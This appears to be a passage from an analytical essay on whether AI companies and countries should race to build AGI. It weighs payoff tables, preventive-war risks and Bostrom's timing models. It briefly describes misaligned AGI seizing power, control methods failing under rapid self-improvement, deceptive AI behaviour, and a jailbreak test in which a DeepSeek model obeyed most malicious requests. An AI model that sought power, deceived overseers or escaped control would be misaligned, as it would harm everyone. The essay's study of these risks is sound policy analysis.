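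Their deeper disagreement is about whether the best safety practices are good enough. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". If Amodei is right, rivals that copy Anthropic become much safer. But if aligning a superintelligence is like guessing Nesov's secret key, where getting most of it right is no better than getting none of it right, the first superintelligence would still be a disaster even if every company copied Anthropic.

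### Whether "someone else will build it" is a good excuse

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, because the recipe is simple: enough computing power and the right data.

This argument is a reply to the charge that a company does harm by joining the race. If others would build AGI nearly as fast, one more developer makes little difference to when it arrives. But for the same reason, the company does little good unless it does something the others would not have done. A company that behaves like its rivals can't defend itself by saying that they would have done the same without it.

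The earlier comparison of probabilities becomes simpler for a company that is deciding whether to take part at all, because it has no chance of being first if it stays out. As before, p is its chance of being first and s the chance that its victory turns out well, while t and t′ are the chances that a rival's victory does, with and without the company in the field. Taking part is better when

p·s + (1−p)·t > t′

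Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has a 20 per cent chance of being first, that its victory would turn out well 60 per cent of the time, and that a rival's would turn out well 40 per cent of the time if the company stayed out. Taking part is then worthwhile as long as it does not push the rivals' figure below 35 per cent. If the company is only slightly safer than its rivals, with a figure of 45 per cent, lowering theirs by little more than one percentage point is enough to cancel the benefit of taking part. A company that is one of several near the front and only slightly more careful than the others can therefore do more harm than good by speeding them up even a little. But if the race to the top works and the rivals' figure rises above 40 per cent, taking part does good even if the company has no chance of being first.

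The excuse is also weaker for a company at the front of a crowded field than for one in the middle. Amodei's claim that others would be nearly as fast is hard to reconcile with his admission that being ahead accelerates the field. If the leader's work makes everyone faster, AI would come later without that work, and the delay might be useful.

Acting on the claim that someone else will build AGI anyway can also make it truer. In 2015 the "someone else" was Google. Altman and Musk then founded OpenAI, which made two well-funded projects, and there were three after some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic. Each founder could cite the existing companies as evidence that AGI was coming anyway, and each new company strengthened that evidence. Heads of AI companies add to the effect when they tell governments that nobody can slow the technology down, because governments are less likely to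 try if experts say it is impossible.

Amodei's change of position suggests that the pace of AI progress was less inevitable than he had thought. In January 2026 he wrote that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", and saw a path to only a slight moderation. By November, although AI had not become harder to build, he was proposing laws to pace frontier AI development. He still thought a stop or a pause was neither possible nor desirable.

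### Joining Anthropic despite the danger

Joe Carlsmith, who co-wrote *Claude's Constitution*, defends taking part in building advanced AI, and is unusually candid about the risks, in a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause this or play an important part in it. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which he summarises as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem.

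He does not believe economic growth or cures for diseases currently justify a risk of this size. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else may do it instead, and that people can misuse even that justification. His example is a person who says others will build it anyway but really wants "to be part of the action". He writes that a wiser world would not allow any company to do what Anthropic is doing.

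He joined because he thinks working there might be his best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well, particularly by helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He also expects the company to do more good than harm, though he does not think this settles whether he should work there. A frontier company is unusually well placed to do alignment research on the most advanced systems and share the results, to show other companies how to test well for danger, and to give governments credible evidence about the risks. He feels worse about AI development when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing elsewhere, and says he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be. He is also wary of arguments that count on Anthropic to do the right thing when this would cripple its business.

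One objection is that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing but all would do better if none raced. On some theories of rational choice, a company should then act as it would want every company to act, because companies that reason the same way will make the same choice. Carlsmith replies that some developers seem determined to race whatever anyone else does. They don't reason this way, so they would not hold back just because Anthropic did.

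His reply shows that one company could not stop everyone by stopping itself, but it leaves open that some others might slow down in response. If the companies determined to continue are years behind, a slowdown among the leaders would still gain time for safety research and an agreement.

Carlsmith does not treat the excuse as permanent. He supports efforts to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter asked what conditions would make dropping out a good idea, but Carlsmith's post had not set any. This is a serious gap. A justification that depends on what others will do should end when they change course, and a company that has not decided in advance what would count as a change of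 course can always find a reason to carry on. Another commenter thought the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. A third replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently.

### From companies to countries

OpenAI's founders soon began to think about countries too. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's ambitions in AI, and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed, and wrote that OpenAI would have to go from a non-profit to a company and then, at a date he marked only as "??", to a "government project".

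Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. In the essay, which he summarised for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence".

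He argued that AGI would speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. According to a forum post, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected superintelligence to bring decisive military power by accelerating every field of science and technology. He thought China could still compete and, if it came first, might be able to set up a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. He considered alignment difficult but probably achievable. A course page at Aalborg University lists a section of the essay titled "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", so he presented the lead as protection against accidents as well as against China.

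Aschenbrenner's version of the argument gives companies less credit than Altman's or Amodei's does. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) quotes his prediction that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. If a rival can steal the results, racing ahead helps the rival too, so he concluded that better security mattered as much as speed. He also had money at stake, since he later founded an investment fund focused on AGI.

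In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks Aschenbrenner's essay against later events and finds it more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to tighten security, but it loosened its export controls and made commercial deals. Dubach also notes that the proposal for a government takeover assumes AI will stay controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened this optimism.

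The idea of a national race has nevertheless spread through Washington. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 report in which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. President Trump has a similar slogan, that whoever wins AI wins. Companies have used the idea too. OpenAI argued against certain rules, including some on copyright, by saying that they would hurt America's chances against China.

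### What the national argument assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the view that a country should race:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The country's security and prosperity depend on who gains this advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

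Together these assumptions give a country a selfish reason to race, but they do not show that its victory would be good for anyone else. The moral version of the argument has to replace the third assumption with the claim that the world would be much better off if this country won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a supporter might defend this claim by arguing that a liberal democracy with a decisive advantage might leave other countries mostly alone or spread liberal democracy, while an authoritarian state would be more likely to spread oppression.

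That may well be true of the United States and China, but it is a prediction about how a democracy would behave with more power than any country has ever had. Mowshowitz writes that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. Amodei also warns that democracies could use the tools they need against autocracies to create tyranny at home. He wants firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, including a ban on using it for mass surveillance of their own citizens. The moral version of the argument depends on such limits holding after a democracy wins the race, when it would be strong enough to ignore them.

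The fourth assumption applies "someone else will build it anyway" to countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to show why this assumption seems to make racing the only sensible choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second is its value to country B. The numbers only rank the outcomes for each country.

| | B does not race | B races |
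|---|---|---|
| A does not race | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 2 each, when they would have had 3 each if neither had raced. Even someone who accepts these numbers should therefore prefer an agreement that both sides can enforce, and race only if they can't get one. The numbers are also wrong if racing makes a catastrophe so likely that A would do better to let B win.

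### Racing for a lead and spending it

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more cautious case for a democratic lead. The company objects to the word "race" because it falsely implies a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over who builds the best models, who puts them to use fastest, whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and which countries stay politically stable. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028.

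There is less reason to hurry in a contest that has no finish, but Anthropic also describes 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity". It argues that more computing power leads to better algorithms and that AI systems will increasingly help build their successors, so an early advantage grows into a durable one. This is close to the second assumption on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list, except that Anthropic does not claim the winner could dominate the world.

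Anthropic's safety argument is that close competition makes everyone careless. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will be reluctant to pass rules. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories are already less careful, reporting that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

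These figures are good evidence that the DeepSeek model was easier to misuse. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a Chinese company built AGI, because a model can refuse malicious requests and still have goals that people would not want. Anthropic also competes with these companies and would gain from the restrictions it recommends.

Restricting a rival's access to technology has one clear advantage over an ordinary race, because a country can get ahead without cutting any of its own safety work. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China, and to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Amodei hopes democracies will then use the extra time to build AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably.

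But a lead over China does not make American companies use the extra time for safety work, because they are also competing with one another. Amodei wanted industry standards and regulation to deal with that competition. In January 2026 he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected both judicious regulation and the export controls that were supposed to create the lead, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn.

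## The case that nobody should race

In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes two responses to the fear that somebody will build a machine that takes over the world and kills everyone. One is to first build a machine that takes over but leaves people alive. The other is to try to stop anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they would be. MIRI moved from the first response to the second, while Aschenbrenner and others who want a national lead have stayed closer to the first.

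Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the country most likely to win. They begin by granting all four assumptions behind the national argument, so their case about the dangers doesn't depend on AGI being far away or overrated.

### Five kinds of catastrophe

They call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they list five ways that AI could cause one:

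1. Misaligned AGI takes over. It seeks power and resources, which are useful for almost any goal, and people lose control of their future.
2. Somebody misuses aligned AGI. A person or group with an obedient AGI uses it to dominate the world.
3. A country starts a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
4. Disruptions accumulate. Rapid advances in AI cause one shock after another, until weakened institutions collapse and cannot recover.
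5. People gradually lose control. Competition pushes them to hand more and more power to AI systems that do what their users want, until society no longer responds to human beings.

Solving alignment would prevent only the first of these five dangers. When somebody misuses an AGI, it causes harm by doing what it is told. A preventive war could begin before anyone had finished an AGI, and people could gradually lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. If each of the five had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19 per cent.

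The risks may not be independent, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that they rest on different assumptions, so a person who dismisses one has little reason to dismiss the rest. A lower chance of one could even mean a higher chance of another. For example, if AGI turned out to be easy to align, misuse might become more likely.

A supporter of racing could answer that victory would deal with several of these risks at once. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would have no serious rivals left to fight, and no competitors to push it into handing its decisions to machines. This is partly right, but victory would come too late to prevent a preventive war. Nobody could stop a winner strong enough to end all competition from misusing its power.

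The list also helps to answer the argument that slowing AI gains little because alignment research needs advanced AI. Even if alignment research does need advanced AI, the other risks need social remedies as well as technical ones. Governments would have to keep AGI away from people who would misuse it. The United States and China would need an agreement that gave the loser of a race less reason to start a war. Somebody would also have to stop competition from gradually pushing people out of decisions. These remedies take time, because legislatures have to debate and pass laws and institutions have to adapt. AI might help with some of this, and there is evidence that language models can improve political discussion. But countries in a race also have a reason to keep their work secret, which would keep the public from debating it.

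Racing would make alignment research harder too. If it doubled the speed of AI development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems and use it in their work before a more dangerous one arrived. More people and computers could make up for this, but a race gives developers reasons to use them elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, drawing on a model by Carlsmith, add that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer that cannot stop when the results are bad.

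### Why the prize makes the race dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also make it dangerous. They grant two assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this and care above all about their own survival.

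If both are true, a country whose rival is close to superintelligence can expect to lose its defences, including its ability to threaten nuclear retaliation, so it has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finishes. Better security doesn't solve the problem. Without it, the other country can steal the project's results and keep up, but a country whose spies are shut out may decide that only force will work.

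Katzke and Futerman see three ways that the leader could avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival has not realised what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- The leader hides how far it has got. This is hard when the project needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- The rival thinks it can still win. But this requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

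Rendall and colleagues take the risk of preventive war seriously but give several reasons to doubt that one would happen. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over what looks like harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a country might take a similar risk if it saw that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

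A race could also lead to war without anyone planning one. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so two countries could each believe they would win. AI might help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep them hidden even from a superintelligence, but a country that feared its weapons could be found and destroyed might still fire sooner in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. These routes to war are more plausible than a deliberate attack because they don't require governments to understand superintelligence or gamble on a first strike.

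If AGI would give its builder a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would also be more serious. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that such a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Control methods are most likely to fail when AI improves that quickly.

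If the builders of a superintelligence did keep control of it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a liberal United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. But they argue that an American superintelligence would make a coup in the United States far more likely, and that a hurried, secret project would leave the public little chance to set limits on it. A country would therefore have to avoid war, keep control of its AI and preserve its democracy to win anything worth having. If the chance of achieving each were 80 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of achieving all three would be about half.

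Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment and then oversee global safety rules. Rendall and colleagues reply that for this to work, China would have to refrain from attacking first, and the United States would then have to intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The United States might lose the race it started, in which case it would have helped bring about the outcome it feared most and pushed its rival to hurry.

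### What the payoff tables show

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use four payoff tables to show how these dangers should affect a country's choice. They start with the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and change one kind of outcome at a time. The table below combines the four versions and gives the value of each outcome to one country, whose rival faces the same choice. As before, the numbers only rank the outcomes.

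| | Case for racing | Add the dangers | Doubt the prize | Add cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| We race, the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| We hold back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Race | Either | Hold back |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Race | Race |

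Adding the dangers lowers the value of a race between the two countries from 2 to 1. This gives both countries more reason to want an agreement, but it gives neither a selfish reason to hold back alone. If its rival races, a country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The payoffs if its rival holds back are unchanged, so racing is still the better choice in both cases.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Racing and holding back are now equally good if the rival holds back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true if a dominant strategy must be better whatever the rival does. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a selfish country with any doubt that its rival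 will hold back should still race.

The last change, which matters most, raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that hold back can work together on safety research, guard against misuse and check that they are both keeping their promises. If a country expects its rival to hold back, it now does better by holding back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but each will settle for a hare if he thinks the other will leave. The final table therefore closes the gap in the argument only for countries that trust each other enough, because racing is still the better choice against a rival that races.

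How much trust is enough depends on the payoffs. Let r be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 5r, while racing is worth 3r + (1−r), or 1 + 2r, so holding back is better if r is more than one third. Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma, but they value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With their payoffs, r only has to be more than one ninth. They conclude that treaty inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

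A government needs less trust in its rival when mutual restraint is much better than racing. But nobody has measured the value of either, and a government that thought mutual restraint was only slightly better than racing alone would want to be almost certain that its rival would hold back too.

The argument would no longer depend on trust if a race between both countries were worse than holding back while the rival raced. One reason it might be, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention, is that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. They leave this out of their tables and say they are unsure whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race.

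### If only the careful hold back

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that although it might be best if nobody raced, no country or company can bring that about alone. If only the careful ones hold back, the careless ones will build AGI. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for everyone.

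Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could lead a rational government to take a terrible risk. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident that it can control it. If it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. If the American government thinks either outcome would be as bad as the United States losing control, it will go ahead, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than a 20 per cent chance.

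This conclusion depends on treating foreign domination as no better than extinction. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Stopping would then carry a 2 per cent risk of extinction and an 18 per cent risk of Chinese domination, compared with a 10 per cent risk of extinction from going ahead. Going ahead would be better only if Chinese domination were at least 44 per cent as bad as extinction. Anyone who sincerely believed the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" would go ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton would not have, since he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test.

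Grace answers the racers' reply in a 2023 TIME article. In an ordinary arms race, she argues, one side can in theory get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints because someone else might sprint, and do it less carefully. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much safer a slower pace is, how much worse it is to come second, how much each extra runner adds to the danger, and how the others respond.

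In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace adds that racing is not necessarily in people's interest just because they are doing it. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a rival's haste is reason enough to hurry. But the thin ice, where everyone falls in together, is a better comparison. The soldiers in a Trojan horse attack the city that lets them in, whereas a misaligned superintelligence built in one country could kill people everywhere, so a country that doesn't build one is still in danger from its neighbour's.

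Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race regardless of what happens. If one country races, its rival may conclude that it must race too and that an agreement is hopeless. Neither they nor Rendall and colleagues think China has committed itself to such a race. This reply is more convincing for two governments that haven't yet decided whether to race than for a company whose competitors are already going as fast as they can.

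The model by Roussel and colleagues includes a case, called "Subversion", much like the one racers fear. The country in front pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A country that "pauses" in this model puts safety first and accepts a slower pace, but it can still win.

Their formulas show how much this restraint lowers the leader's chance of winning. Suppose two well-informed enemies are in a winner-takes-all contest, and the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both raced. If the leader pauses and the other country keeps racing, the leader's chance of winning falls to about 67 per cent. The risk of catastrophe also falls, from 15 per cent to about 5 per cent, because only the other country's system is now dangerous. On these numbers the leader should pause, whatever its rival does, if it thinks a catastrophe would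 be at least about as bad as a safe win would be good.

If the two countries are level, pausing alone achieves much less. It lowers a country's chance of winning from 50 to about 18 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent. A country should pause alone only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about nine times as bad as a safe win would be good. The racers' reply is therefore strong when the careful side has no lead, but much weaker when it is well ahead. The model leaves out competition from third countries, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make pausing rational less often.

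A careful country can also help make a careless rival safer without racing against it. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country should share what it learns about alignment even if it gets nothing in return. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Soviets lost nothing by using better devices, but an AI developer may have to accept a delay in order to use a safer method.

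## Whether caring about the future for its own sake favours racing

A country that shares safety research with a rival makes the rival's victory less dangerous. A country that wants AGI to go well gains from this even if it loses the race, but one that wants above all to win has helped a competitor and gained nothing. Winning has instrumental value for the first country, which wants it as a means to a good outcome, and terminal value for the second, which wants it for its own sake.

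Supporters of the moral version of the argument for racing value a good long-run future for its own sake, and value being first only as far as it makes that future more likely. They should therefore be content to lose to a rival who would do equally well, and should hope to lose to one who would do better.

Trillions of people might one day live, but they never would if racing caused the disaster. Caring about the future for its own sake can still make the race seem more urgent, because it may feel irresponsible to leave those people's fate to somebody else.

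### The size of the future

Suppose that the future is either good, with a value of V, or lost, with a value of zero. In the earlier comparison of probabilities, racing is then the better choice when

V × [p·s + (1−p)·t] > V × [q·s′ + (1−q)·t′]

V multiplies both sides, so it cancels, and the choice depends on the same probabilities as before. A larger future raises the stakes but doesn't change which choice is better. Against the milder rival in the earlier example, racing gave a 0.42 chance of a good outcome and not racing gave 0.525. If a good future would contain a trillion people, racing is worth 420 billion lives on average and not racing is worth 525 billion, so racing is still the worse choice, now by 105 billion lives. Against the dangerous rival, where the chances were 0.34 and 0.28, racing is still the better choice, by 60 billion lives.

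The size of the future does matter when racing brings other benefits that don't depend on it, such as profits or an earlier cure for a disease. Suppose these benefits are worth 2 billion lives. Racing against the milder rival lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.105. If a good future would contain only 10 billion people, the expected loss is about 1 billion lives, and the benefits outweigh it. If it would contain a trillion, the expected loss is 105 billion lives, far more than the benefits are worth. People who care about the long-run future therefore have less reason than others to race for these side benefits. By the same reasoning, they should not worry much about the financial cost of racing if it improves the odds.

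### What a year of delay costs

Delay is harder to dismiss, because it makes the good future smaller. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the part of the universe that humanity can reach. Each year of delay in developing this technology means fewer lives worth living. Many writers now use "astronomical waste" for the loss of the whole future, but Bostrom meant the loss caused by delay.

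He thought this loss was extremely large. Yet he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible and count future people equally with themselves, should try to make technological development safe rather than fast, because delay loses only part of the future that extinction would destroy entirely. If a good future would last a billion years, for example, and each year would be equally valuable, a year's delay would lose a billionth of it. Raising the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent would then justify a delay of about 11 million years.

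Even on this view, waiting is dangerous if something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. This was Yudkowsky's reason for haste in 1999, when he expected a nanotechnology war. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs this yearly background risk against the single large risk of launching AGI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises the result as showing that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, because a technique that made a launch somewhat safer could persuade a selfish developer to launch instead of waiting.

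Bostrom's 2026 paper starts from a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will soon die anyway. He thinks comparing building superintelligence to Russian roulette is misleading, because people are already dying of disease and old age.

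His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

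This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on how long superintelligence would let people live. If they could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, it would fall to 33 per cent. The threshold also can't be used to decide when to launch, because the model leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want somebody to build superintelligence eventually.

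A rough calculation shows how far a one-year delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to save more lives than it loses. Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of a population of a little over 8 billion. The calculation assumes that AGI would end all these deaths immediately, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that only people alive today count. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent now, launching at once saves 90 per cent of these people on average. If developers wait a year, 99.25 per cent of them will still be alive at the launch, so waiting saves more people only if the risk has fallen below about 9.3 per cent, a cut of about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, a cut of about 0.4 points is enough, because the people who die during the delay would have had only a 50 per cent chance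 of surviving an immediate launch.

The table compares this result with the loss from delay for people who also count future generations. The second row adds an invented yearly risk of 0.1 per cent that something other than AI destroys civilisation. All three rows assume a 10 per cent risk from launching now.

| Who counts | What a year's delay costs | Cut in AI risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
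| Everyone in a billion-year future | A billionth of the future | About a ten-millionth of a percentage point |
| Everyone in a billion-year future, with other dangers | About a thousandth of the future, on average | About 0.1 percentage points |
| Only people alive today | About 0.75 per cent of them | About 0.7 percentage points |

Even people who care only about those alive today should often be willing to wait. If three years of research would cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, waiting would save about 93 per cent of people now living, while launching at once would save 90 per cent. But they should not wait decades for small improvements, as someone who also cares about all future generations might.

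The calculation leaves out a great deal. AGI would not end death immediately, since new treatments need trials and factories. If it prevented only half of all deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by only about half as much to be worthwhile. The calculation also counts deaths rather than years of life, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old and a catastrophe would kill children too. Counting years would favour waiting, unless AGI gave the old as many extra years as the young. Finally, besides their own survival, many living people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue.

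In Bostrom's more elaborate models of timing, the best choice is usually to launch as soon as possible when the risk is low, and mostly to wait less than ten years when it is higher. Waiting makes most sense when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because developers soon have what they need if it is very fast and gain little by waiting if it has almost stalled. The best delay is longer for people who are reluctant to risk the life they have for a much longer one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

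These models probably make short delays look worse than they are. In them, each person has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual death rate. That rate implies that people have forty years left on average, which is reasonable, but most deaths come late in life, so far fewer than 2.5 per cent of people would die during a one-year delay.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom writes that, other things equal, people who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But not all older people want to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58, attacks Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He fears that the race towards superintelligence could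 kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom's two papers are consistent because he counts different people in each. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that he has left out other important factors and had originally planned to analyse timing from the perspective of reducing existential risk as well. Someone who uses the 2026 paper to argue for speed is therefore relying on concern for people alive today. That is a serious moral concern, but it differs from caring about the long-run future for its own sake.

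### Wanting AGI soon and wanting to build it

Even a good argument for having AGI soon is not an argument for building it oneself. A patient with Alzheimer's disease would benefit as much from a cure developed with Chinese AGI as from one developed with American AGI. Someone who wants AGI soon for the patient's sake should be pleased if a rival is ahead, provided its system is equally safe, and might do more good by helping the rival than by competing with it. A race could also delay the cure, because projects that keep their results secret from one another waste time on the same problems.

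After 2002, by contrast, Yudkowsky still meant to build the AI himself but was willing to take as long as the problem required. People who want to race usually want AGI both soon and in their own hands, so each wish can seem to support the other. Companies have a reason to blur the two, because "people are dying while we wait" is a more attractive justification for haste than "our competitor may win".

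The two wishes can also conflict. Bostrom's advice for many of his scenarios is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and to stay fairly fast for about another year. In some scenarios it is even worth speeding up earlier work to reach this stage sooner. But a developer with a rival a few weeks behind may feel unable to pause when pausing would do the most good. Somebody who wants AGI soon should therefore care a great deal about whether the leading developer, whoever that is, is able to pause. Bostrom adds that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

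### Whose values the future would reflect

The best reason to care who wins is that humanity could survive, become rich and still miss most of what would have been worth having. The philosopher William MacAskill worries about a permanently mediocre future of this kind. If one winner's values would lead to a much better future than another's, V differs between the two sides of the comparison and no longer cancels.

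This seems to help the racers, since each believes its own values are better. But it also gives them a reason for doubt. A well-meaning European power that had permanently fixed its values in 1750 would have fixed its acceptance of slavery too. The winner of a race today could lock in similar mistakes without noticing them.

Differences between the possible winners may also matter less than the faults they share. Suppose our victory would lead to a future 10 per cent as good as the best possible one, and a rival's victory to a future 5 per cent as good. Raising our chance of winning by 30 percentage points would then gain 1.5 per cent of the best possible future (0.3 × the 5-point difference). An agreement to let later generations correct our mistakes would gain more if it improved both futures by 2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and a rival's future could be far worse, for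 example under a cruel and permanent dictatorship, so racing to impose one's values makes more sense against a tyrant than against a company with slightly different views about the good life.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI acts on the wishes that people would share on reflection, is one way to avoid a contest over values. If every serious project adopted this aim in the same form, nobody's values would give them a reason to prefer their own project, and the only question would be which project was most likely to succeed. But projects could still disagree about whose wishes to include and what to do if those wishes had little in common. An AI that acted on what people would want after long reflection might also overrule what they actually voted for.

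### Handing power to an aligned AI

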